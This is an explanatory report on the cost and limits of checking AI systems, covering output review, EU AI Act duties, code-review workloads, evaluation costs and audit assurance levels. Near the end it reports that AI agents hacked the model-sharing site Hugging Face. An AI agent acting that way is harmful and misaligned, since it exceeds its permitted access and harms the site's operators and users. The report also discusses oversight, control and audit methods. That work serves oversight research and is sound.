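# The cost and residual harm of verifying AI systems

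## What checking an AI system involves and what risk remains

Verifying an AI system means gathering evidence on whether the system, or one of its outputs, meets a stated requirement. The requirement can be small (the total in this summary matches the invoice) or large (this diagnostic tool works as well for women as for men). Hospitals, banks, software firms and public agencies all do some of this work because AI systems make mistakes. Checking costs money, mostly for skilled people's time, and never catches everything. An organisation that relies on AI therefore has to decide how much checking to pay for and prepare for the failures that get through. It needs records that show what happened, a way to repair the damage, and the ability to limit the system or switch it off.

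Verification is one part of oversight, the system of people, rules and tools for watching an AI system and correcting or stopping it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity. Someone must be assigned to do it, with the training to recognise problems and the authority to act on them.

### Single outputs and whole systems

A person can check one output or action of an AI system, such as a translated letter or a payment proposed by an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps). Checking the system as a whole requires different evidence. Someone who compares a translated letter with the original can tell whether that translation is right, but learns very little about the next thousand. They could estimate the system's error rate by testing it on a thousand letters, though they still wouldn't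 know which later translations will be wrong.

Gaube and colleagues work through a hospital example. An AI tool scans CT images of the head for bleeding and highlights suspect regions. A radiologist reads each image and corrects the tool's report when it is wrong. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. If the tool does badly on some group of conditions, the clinical lead can suspend it for those conditions and report the problem to the vendor. One person may do several of these jobs. For example, the radiologist who corrects a report may also notice that the same mistake keeps coming back, and pass that on.

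Outside hospitals, the work seems to be divided in much the same way. Users check individual outputs, often because nobody else sees them in time. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, decides how many outputs are reviewed and by whom. The developer, which builds the model or system, runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the system can do or tends to do. Independent auditors examine a system or a company against stated criteria, and regulators set some of those criteria and enforce them.

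The European Union's AI Act legally requires part of this for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and the safety components of medical devices. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider (roughly, the developer) to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. The provider must then show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. *Article 26*, in the same edition, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system in operation. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

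In one case, the law requires checks on individual outputs. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. None of these high-risk rules applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act names and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

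### Before, during and after the act

When a check happens matters as much as what it checks. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the words "control" and "oversight", and found that the terms were vague and often used interchangeably. They propose using "control" for operational work that people do before or while the system acts, to prevent a failure. "Oversight" would mean either reviewing what the system has already done or working at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them, or give managers a reason to avoid the next one.

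This is a narrower meaning of "oversight" than the usual one. Article 14 of the AI Act is titled "Human oversight", but its requirements include a stop button, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. Timing alone doesn't determine whether they class something as oversight or control. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. They class this as oversight even though it usually happens before release, because finding a weakness prevents nothing until somebody builds a control to deal with it.

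The table groups checks by when they happen and by whether they examine a single output or a whole system. "The act" means the moment a single output takes effect or, for a whole system, the period when it is in use.

| | One output or action | The whole system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | A clerk approves a payment before the agent sends it; a fixed rule blocks payments above a limit | Evaluations, red-teaming and conformity assessment ahead of release |
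| During | An operator halts an agent partway through a task | Staff follow error rates and alarms while the system runs |
| After | A reviewer samples last week's answers; a customer appeals against a decision | Audits of past operation; investigation of incidents |

Checks made beforehand work only to the extent that people can specify what the system may and may not do. This is feasible for a payment limit but much harder for a general-purpose assistant. Checks made while the system is acting are limited by human reaction time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers build the limits into the device. They also doubt that a person can usefully supervise an AI model in real time as it changes code in a complex system, since even the system's developers often cannot foresee what a change will do. Automated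 tests can still catch some of the faults. Human approval adds little protection if the approver has no real option to refuse.

The value of a check made afterwards depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it spots it soon enough, but nobody can reverse a self-driving car's collision. Whenever a check is made, it is useless unless somebody can recognise the failure, and Manheim and Homewood treat this as essential to all oversight.

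Some checks can count as either control or oversight, depending on whether the system is defined to include the person checking. Suppose an AI system drafts letters and an employee reads each one before it goes out. The reading is control if the system includes the employee, because it happens before the system acts, but it is oversight of a finished product if the system is only the software. Manheim and Homewood raise the same question about a factory line and its quality inspector, and leave the choice to management, provided that management documents it. The letter's recipient is affected by whether the employee reads it before or after it is sent, not by how the check is classified.

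### Residual risk and residual harm

Safety engineers have established terms for the risk that remains after such checks. Many of them are in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards organisations for committees that write safety standards. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. Every product carries some risk. An earlier edition, quoted in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, puts this more bluntly: "There can be no absolute safety: some risk will remain". The 2014 guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that nobody takes the name as a guarantee.

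Risk remains mostly because guards fail or people get round them, users ignore instructions, and a measure that lowers one risk can raise another. For these reasons, ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. A human reviewer who checks an AI system's output is a kind of guard, and can also fail or be bypassed. Designers can also protect people only against hazards that somebody has recognised. Manheim and Homewood think this limit is especially serious for the most advanced AI systems, which may carry risks that nobody has thought to look for.

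The EU AI Act also allows some risk to remain. Article 9 requires providers to reduce residual risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets this as the engineering rule ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which providers keep reducing risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. But Article 9 does not mention cost where it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible". It also gives no figure for how much error or bias is acceptable. Teichmann expects the acceptable amount of risk to shrink over time, because a provider can hardly defend a risk that its competitors have learned to remove.

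Residual risk is a forecast, whereas residual harm is the harm that people actually suffer despite checking, together with the harm that checking itself causes. Teichmann uses "residual harm" only for what remains after mitigation. The wider meaning is needed because reviewers can also cause harm, for example by changing a right answer to a wrong one. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that human overseers sometimes introduce errors and biases of their own. A reviewer can also harm a patient by delaying an urgent scan, which a count of missed errors would leave out.

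### A model of what slips through

Four quantities relate the cost of checking to the errors it misses: N, the number of outputs in a period; p, the share of outputs that are wrong; r, the share that somebody reviews; and d, the detection rate, which is the share of errors in reviewed outputs that the review catches.

The outputs contain N × p errors. If reviewers choose their share at random, they come across N × p × r of those errors and catch N × p × r × d. Subtracting the caught errors from the total leaves the ones that slip through:

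missed errors = N × p × (1 − r × d)

The reviewing time is N × r × the minutes per review.

The table uses invented numbers to compare reviewing all of an AI system's outputs with reviewing half of them. A company's system produces 100,000 outputs a month, and 2% of them are wrong. Staff spend five minutes on each output they review and catch 90% of the errors in those outputs. The comparison assumes a full-time month of 160 hours.

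| Per month | All outputs reviewed | Half reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the outputs | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 1,800 | 900 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 1,100 |
| Reviewing time | about 8,300 hours | about 4,200 hours |
| Full-time staff | 52 | 26 |

Reviewing only half as much would halve the cost of review but raise the number of missed errors from 200 to 1,100, or five and a half times as many. That total includes all 1,000 errors in the unreviewed half and 100 in the reviewed half. Because the company already reviews everything, it would need better reviews or a more accurate system to get below 200.

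Checking looks like worse value as a model becomes more accurate, because staff spend more time for each error they catch. When they review all 100,000 outputs, each caught error takes about 4.6 hours of work. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, the missed errors fall to 100, but staff still have to read every output, so each caught error takes about 9.3 hours.

Managers also see only some of the figures in the table. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses nearly the same formula for institutions such as patent offices and courts, and points out that they observe and respond to only the errors their reviewers detect. In the example, halving the review reduces detected errors from 1,800 to 900. A manager who tracked only that number might conclude that quality had improved.

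The 90% detection rate is optimistic for some kinds of review. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewing AI-written drafts caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one item. At that rate, the company would miss about 1,300 errors a month even if it reviewed every output. Human reviewers also miss some errors.

The model is too optimistic in treating d as fixed however hard the staff have to work. Naito argues that review is meaningful only while the total time the outputs need fits within the reviewers' available hours. Beyond that point, reviewers skip some outputs or read each one more hastily. Naito calls this constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites research on patent examiners that is consistent with it. After promotions that reduced their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were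 less often valid. Naito also calculates that if the reviewing load rises by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

The formula also assumes that somebody fixes every error a reviewer catches. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision, coverage × detection × remediation, which multiplies r × d by the share of detected failures that people fix. If staff in the example fixed only 95% of the errors they caught, 290 errors would cause harm each month instead of 200. The formula also omits false alarms, which are correct outputs that a reviewer flags as wrong. With 98,000 correct outputs a month, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 980 false alarms.

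Finally, the model counts all errors equally, so a misspelt street name and a tenfold overdose each add one to the total. Anyone deciding how much to review therefore needs to know which outputs could do serious harm. Reviewing those outputs instead of a random half could prevent far more harm in the same 4,200 hours.

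## Why checking AI output takes skilled people's time

The worked example above allowed five minutes for each review. A clerk comparing a total with an invoice needs far less, but a lawyer checking an AI-drafted memo may need hours. Most of the difference comes from how much the reviewer has to find out before judging the output.

### What a check consists of

Suppose a lawyer is reviewing a four-page AI-written memo that cites ten cases. The lawyer first has to decide what to check: the case names, the quotations, the statements of what each court held, or the argument that rests on them. Nothing in the text shows which parts are weak. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh (2026) compares the job to supervising a very fast and polished intern who presents good and bad work with the same confidence.

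Next, the lawyer needs evidence from outside the memo, since rereading it shows only whether it is self-consistent. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses describe drafting with AI, then going to Google or a primary source for the facts. One legal partner refused to rely on AI for current law without a way to verify that it was up to date.

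After finding the case, the lawyer has to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it, because a real, correctly named case can be about something else. A computer can do this part for a machine-checked proof, but a legal memo isn't written in a form that a computer can check this way.

Checkers also have trouble knowing when to stop. Feigh points out that people who create something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough. A checker, however, doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. A lawyer who has found nine citations correct still can't assume the tenth is correct, and after finding an error, the lawyer must correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix needed more work.

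Omissions are the main reason a thorough check can take as long as the task itself. A lawyer checking an AI-written memo can look up the ten cases it cites fairly quickly. But to find a case the memo should have cited but didn't, the lawyer has to redo the research.

Lawyers disagree about how much the time spent checking AI output matters. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal site, rejects the idea that checking cancels out the value of AI, arguing that verification was always the lawyer's job. A reader replied that invented material makes checking a real problem, mainly in legal research and less in transactional work. That distinction seems right, because a lawyer drafting a contract can compare it with the agreed terms, while one asking for research usually doesn't know the answer yet.

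### Why the checker needs to know the work

Using an AI tool saves time on a task only if

prompting + checking + (share of outputs needing repair × time to repair and recheck) < doing the task by hand

Checking AI output takes little time in one newsroom. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations what human checking costs them. None had measured it, but an editor at the regional daily Bergens Tidende gave an estimate. Reporters there write their own articles, an AI model writes a short version of each, and the reporter checks it. The check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. About one AI version in ten needs a fix.

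Even with the least favourable of these numbers, the reporter saves time. If checking takes two minutes, writing by hand takes three and one version in ten has to be rewritten from scratch, the reporter spends an average of 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3 minutes per version. An editor then spends another minute or two on each short version. If a handwritten version would have gone out without the editor's check, these numbers no longer give a saving. The estimates come from an interested party, and the newspaper helps to fund Trattner's research centre, as Trattner discloses.

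The reporter checks the summary quickly because they already know the story. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read. A colleague checking the same summary would have to read the article first, and someone checking an AI-written market analysis would have to work out what a right answer looks like. Trattner suggests this explains much of the difference between the newsroom's experience and office workers' complaints.

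Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming contests, could not reliably judge AI output in fields they did not fully understand. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* adds that such users may not even notice that something has gone wrong. So the checker usually has to be someone who could have done the task. Checking whether a web page leaks customers' data, for example, takes someone who could have built it securely, though anyone can see whether a button on the page works.

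Skilled people also tend to be accountable for the result. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reads AI output line by line because of that accountability, and reports working harder than before. Feigh traces the difficulty to a problem David Woods described in 1985, in which automation has practical authority but the human keeps the responsibility.

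### What happened to review at one company

Software firms have the best data on this because their systems record who reviewed what. A developer submits a change as a "pull request", a colleague normally reads it, and the change is then merged into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

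He et al. estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. Across the company, output per developer rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, but He et al. cannot say how much of that increase came from AI, because AI reached all developers at once.

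That comparison covers only writing code. The figures for review are plain trends, since automated review also arrived for everybody at about the same time. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

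Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how much the humans did. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes the shares and volumes cover the same months.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without a comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human reviewed | 11 | 99 |

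(The April column adds up to slightly more than 310 because the published shares are rounded.)

The number of reviews with a written comment grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Commented reviews therefore increased with the number of reviewers but hardly at all with the number of changes waiting. Changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems, but the records don't show which ones did and which were given without reading the change.

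Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature there.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality, because reverts should have jumped if the thinner review had let through many changes that broke the product at once. It is much weaker evidence that the code is as good as before. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were reading the code. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can take far longer than two weeks to surface. He and colleagues had no data on incidents and could not tell whether a later fix touched the same file as the earlier change.

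In the same data, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. These figures don't show whether developers were clearing old faults that nobody had had time for or repairing new ones.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who had reviewed code before AI wrote much of it, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume than before and 22% found it easier. Reviews that were less thorough than they wanted had become more common according to 47% and less common according to 19%. Similarly, 49% reported an increase in authors who could not explain their own changes, while 26% reported a decrease. One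 interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and hearing "AI just did this and I left it like that".

Deciding what to check has also become harder. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely. Now they often can't tell how much of it the colleague wrote or even looked at, and one interviewee reviews every change as closely as an intern's. But 71% said that their reviewing had moved towards design and intent. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI tools fixed the small faults first. Pull requests also lacked context less often than before.

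AI review tools have not removed the bottleneck. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, most respondents who used AI to review thought it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet they reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't use it. The researchers suspect that heavy workloads drive people to the tools, which is plausible, but a survey taken at one moment can't confirm it. Only 9% of the people they emailed responded, and overloaded people may have been more eager to respond, or too busy to do so.

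### How many hours checking takes

Neither study timed the checking itself. The best-known trial of working time with AI, now out of date, did not isolate checking time either. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

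In this trial, Becker and colleagues varied only whether developers could use AI. The 19% is the change in total working time, which included checking along with other work. Feigh nevertheless cites the trial to support the claim that checking can cancel the gains from AI, and describes the developers as slower once the work included a verification step.

The tools have also changed a great deal since the trial. METR, which ran it, began repeating it in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the original trial were now 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval that also included zero. METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back tasks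 they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR's staff think AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025.

The remaining evidence on hours spent checking comes from surveys, most of them by companies with something to sell. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects several, and People Matters reports one by Glean.

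| Sponsor | What it sells | What respondents reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sage | Accounting software | 48% of finance professionals spend 15 or more hours a week on verification |
| Foxit | Document software | Ordinary users save 3.6 hours a week with AI and spend 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing its output |
| Workday | Personnel and finance software | About 37% of the time saved goes on correcting and rewriting |
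| Glean | AI tools for the workplace | 6.4 hours a week go on making AI output usable |
| Insightsoftware | Accounting software | Checking creates extra work frequently for 20% and sometimes for 63% |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. Glean includes the time people spend giving the tool context, before there is anything to check. Workday counts rework, which comes after a check has found a fault. Sage surveyed finance staff, who presumably verify more than most people do. Sage also sells accounting software, and it can profit from its report's recommendation that companies put "reviewability" ahead of autonomy.

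Self-reports are a poor way to measure how much AI helps people work. Developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. When METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier error, gave the lowest estimates of value.

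Trattner's remark that these numbers come from "surveys, not stopwatches" applies to all of the surveys, so a net saving calculated from them is the difference between two guesses. Foxit's ordinary users lose 14 minutes a week by this calculation, but a 10% error in either number could mean they save time instead. If they had already allowed for checking when they estimated the time saved, subtracting it counts it twice. The surveys are good evidence that many people spend noticeable time checking AI output, but not enough to establish whether AI saves time overall.

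### When the recipient does the checking

A lawyer who sends off the ten-case memo without reading it saves an afternoon. If the memo ends up in a court filing, opposing counsel and the judge's staff each have to look up the ten cases, but the lawyer's own records show only the time saved. *AI Debt* (2026) calls this a debt. People who produce AI material faster than they validate it build up an obligation to repair it, and the repair often falls on somebody else: a judge, a teacher, a journal's reviewer, a manager or a client.

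Office workers call such material "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. In September 2025 BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American employees, and 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients estimated that each piece took almost two hours to deal with. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that the researchers used this figure to estimate a loss of US$9 million a year for a firm of 10,000 people, or $900 per employee. The estimate relies on self-reported time, so it has all the same weaknesses.

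Software maintainers decide what goes into an open-source project, and the projects' own records show how often people review code written by AI agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced agent-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of those that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. Humans therefore now review roughly six in seven of the agent-written changes that are merged, plus an unknown number that are not merged.

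At He's company, by contrast, human review became rarer. The difference may arise because a company can route changes to automated reviewers by policy, whereas open-source maintainers often deal with strangers. The reviewer isn't always a maintainer, though. For 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who ran the agent, compared with 22% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn that independent review can look more or less common for agents' code than for people's, depending on how one classifies that developer.

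The total time spent on checking also depends on how many people receive the output. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made study materials in a university course, recommends that a named tutor check the material before release, especially in large introductory courses. In a hypothetical course of 300 students, a tutor might spend two hours checking a handout. If each student instead spent ten minutes checking it, they would spend 50 hours in total and do it worse, because they are still learning the subject. The recommendation is conditional on departments counting the tutor's hours as part of the workload. Otherwise, graduate teachers on insecure contracts would end up doing the checking unpaid. Course teams should also log the time spent and the changes made for each item, so that they notice when checking becomes less careful.

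### Keeping people who can check

If checking needs people who could have done the work, organisations have to keep training such people, and AI may interfere with that. In 2026 Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments on developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help and some without. They report that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and on average brought no significant gain in efficiency (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

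Code review is mostly reading and debugging code, so these learners were losing the skills they would need to check the tool. The result concerns people learning new material. It does not show that experienced developers forget how to read code, or that learners who use AI never catch up.

Review used to be part of the training. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, and 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors now felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini, who models the economics of verification with Hui and Wu, calls the wider problem a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the entry-level work that gives people the experience to verify.

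Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield focus on the companies that build the most advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin et al. quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and propose "comprehension audits" to test whether people understand what they approve.

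An auditor who does not report to the development team would pick a piece of research work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible would then explain it in a meeting, without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and to know the findings well. They would not have to explain how the model's internal workings produce its behavior, because the field as a whole can't. The standard applies to the team collectively, so each key part needs at least one member who understands it.

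If the team fails, it stops developing that piece and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to roll back affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues expect the overhead to be modest because the auditors only sample the work. They also expect staff to be more careful if they know they might be audited, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine.

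Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 to show that human attention is being spread more thinly. The projects produced more code, and human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They wrote far fewer still per line of code from accounts that submit it automatically.

The number of review comments per line needs careful interpretation because it gives the most weight to the largest changes. If a project merges ten changes of 100 lines, with five comments on each, it has 50 comments per thousand lines. If one of those changes grows to 9,100 machine-generated lines and still gets five comments, the rate drops to 5 per thousand, even though the number of comments per change is the same. The per-line rate is a better measure of how much code people have looked at closely, while the per-change rate is a better measure of whether reviewers have changed their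 habits.

An audit avoids this problem by testing a team's understanding directly instead of inferring it from comments. It would not catch every fault, since a team can understand its design well and still overlook a bug. It would also need auditors who can tell a sound explanation from a fluent one, and people with that skill are probably already in demand as reviewers.

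## What it costs to test, audit and certify a whole system

Checking a single output mostly takes a reader's time. Checking a whole system also takes computing power, and outside reviewers need information that the developer keeps confidential. The main system-level checks are evaluations, audits and, in the EU, conformity assessments.

| Check | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out |
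| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Test tasks, computing time and often human results for comparison | The developer, a government institute or an outside research group | Scores for what the system can do or tends to do |
| Audit | Company documents, interviews with staff, access to models | Independent reviewers | A report on whether the company's claims and practices hold up |
| EU conformity assessment | Technical documentation, test results, a quality management system | Usually the provider, sometimes with a certification body | A declaration of conformity and a CE mark |

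### Evaluations

The cheapest evaluations ask a model fixed questions and score its answers. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of testing costs, puts the total cost of HELM, a 2022 project that ran 30 language models through 42 such tests, at roughly $100,000. Researchers later found that they could rank the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing, because a few of the questions account for most of the differences between models. One shortened test keeps 100 of 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2%.

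Agents cost more to test because they work through many steps, and the tester pays for the text the model reads and writes at each one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine sets of tasks. That averages less than $2 a run, but costs varied widely. Running one agent once through the whole of GAIA, a set of tasks, cost between $7.80 and $2,829.

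The price of testing an agent depends on the model, how much text the agent may use, and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). One group of testers found that costs differed 33-fold between agent set-ups on identical tasks. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. On a set of web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

Most of these prices cover only one attempt at each task, and an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. On a customer-service test called τ-bench, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed in all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would complete fewer than 2% of them eight times in a row, so it evidently handles some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A single run can't distinguish the two. Running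 everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Shortening the tests saves much less with agents. The best method that Hugging Face reports keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time, which cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. At best, that would reduce the $320,000 to about $91,000. The method preserves the ranking of the agents, which is enough for someone choosing a product. It suits safety testing less well because it drops the tasks that earlier agents nearly always failed, and success on one of those could be the first sign of a dangerous new ability.

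No general method exists for shortening tests that require training a model. The Well, a collection of scientific datasets, is an extreme case. Evaluating a new model design across the whole collection takes 80 training runs, each lasting 12 hours on a high-end chip.

| What one evaluation covers | Cost reported by Hugging Face |
| --- | --- |
| One language model on HELM's fixed questions, through a paid service | $85 to $10,926 |
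| One agent on GAIA | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| One new model design on The Well | about $2,400 |
| One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | about $5,500 |
| One agent reproducing 20 research papers from scratch (PaperBench) | about $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine sets of agent tasks, one run each | about $40,000 |

Prices per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) fall over time, and some of the models behind these figures are already old. But newer agents can use far more tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents steadily larger token budgets and recorded how their scores changed. About 8% of the tasks in the institute's cybersecurity suite were solved only by agents with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model tested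 could complete it until the budget reached 30 million tokens.

Testing with too small a token budget can also understate what a system can do. AISI measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. More tokens help most where the agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

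Larger token budgets and repeated runs raise the cost of a test. As a rough example, suppose a test has 78 tasks and tokens cost $15 per million, the input price of one leading model in the Hugging Face survey. One attempt at each task with 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2,900. Eight attempts at each task, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost up to $468,000, or 160 times as much. The actual cost would be lower if agents finished early or the seller discounted repeated text, and higher if the agents wrote a lot, because output costs more than input.

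Scores on long tasks also need human results for comparison. To show that an agent can do work that takes a specialist 32 hours, evaluators first have to time specialists doing it. Two human attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 3,200 hours, and more if some attempts failed. The fees could easily exceed $1 million, on top of the cost of writing the tasks. By the time the specialists finished, a new model might already solve most of the tasks.

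Finally, auditors have to examine what the agents did. METR, which ran the developer trial described earlier, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and METR used AI models to analyse them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost of that analysis at roughly $400,000. The incident was unusually large, but it gives some idea of what it can cost to inspect many agents closely, even when AI models do most of the reading.

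### Audits and the four levels of assurance

Besides evaluating a system, an audit can examine whether the company tells the truth about it and follows its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best. At higher levels, auditors get more access and more time, and readers of the audit report have more reason to rely on its conclusions.

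| Level | Duration | Access | Who audits | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs; safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Accredited auditors, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
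| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

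At level 1 the auditors largely take the company's word for anything they haven't tested. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not an undisclosed model. At level 2 they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, though a company intent on deceiving them could probably still do so. Level 3 audits should catch most concealment. At level 4 the auditors assume that the company is well funded and intends to cheat, and they borrow methods used to verify arms-control treaties.

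Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, only level 1 was in use. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027, if somebody invested heavily in the methods.

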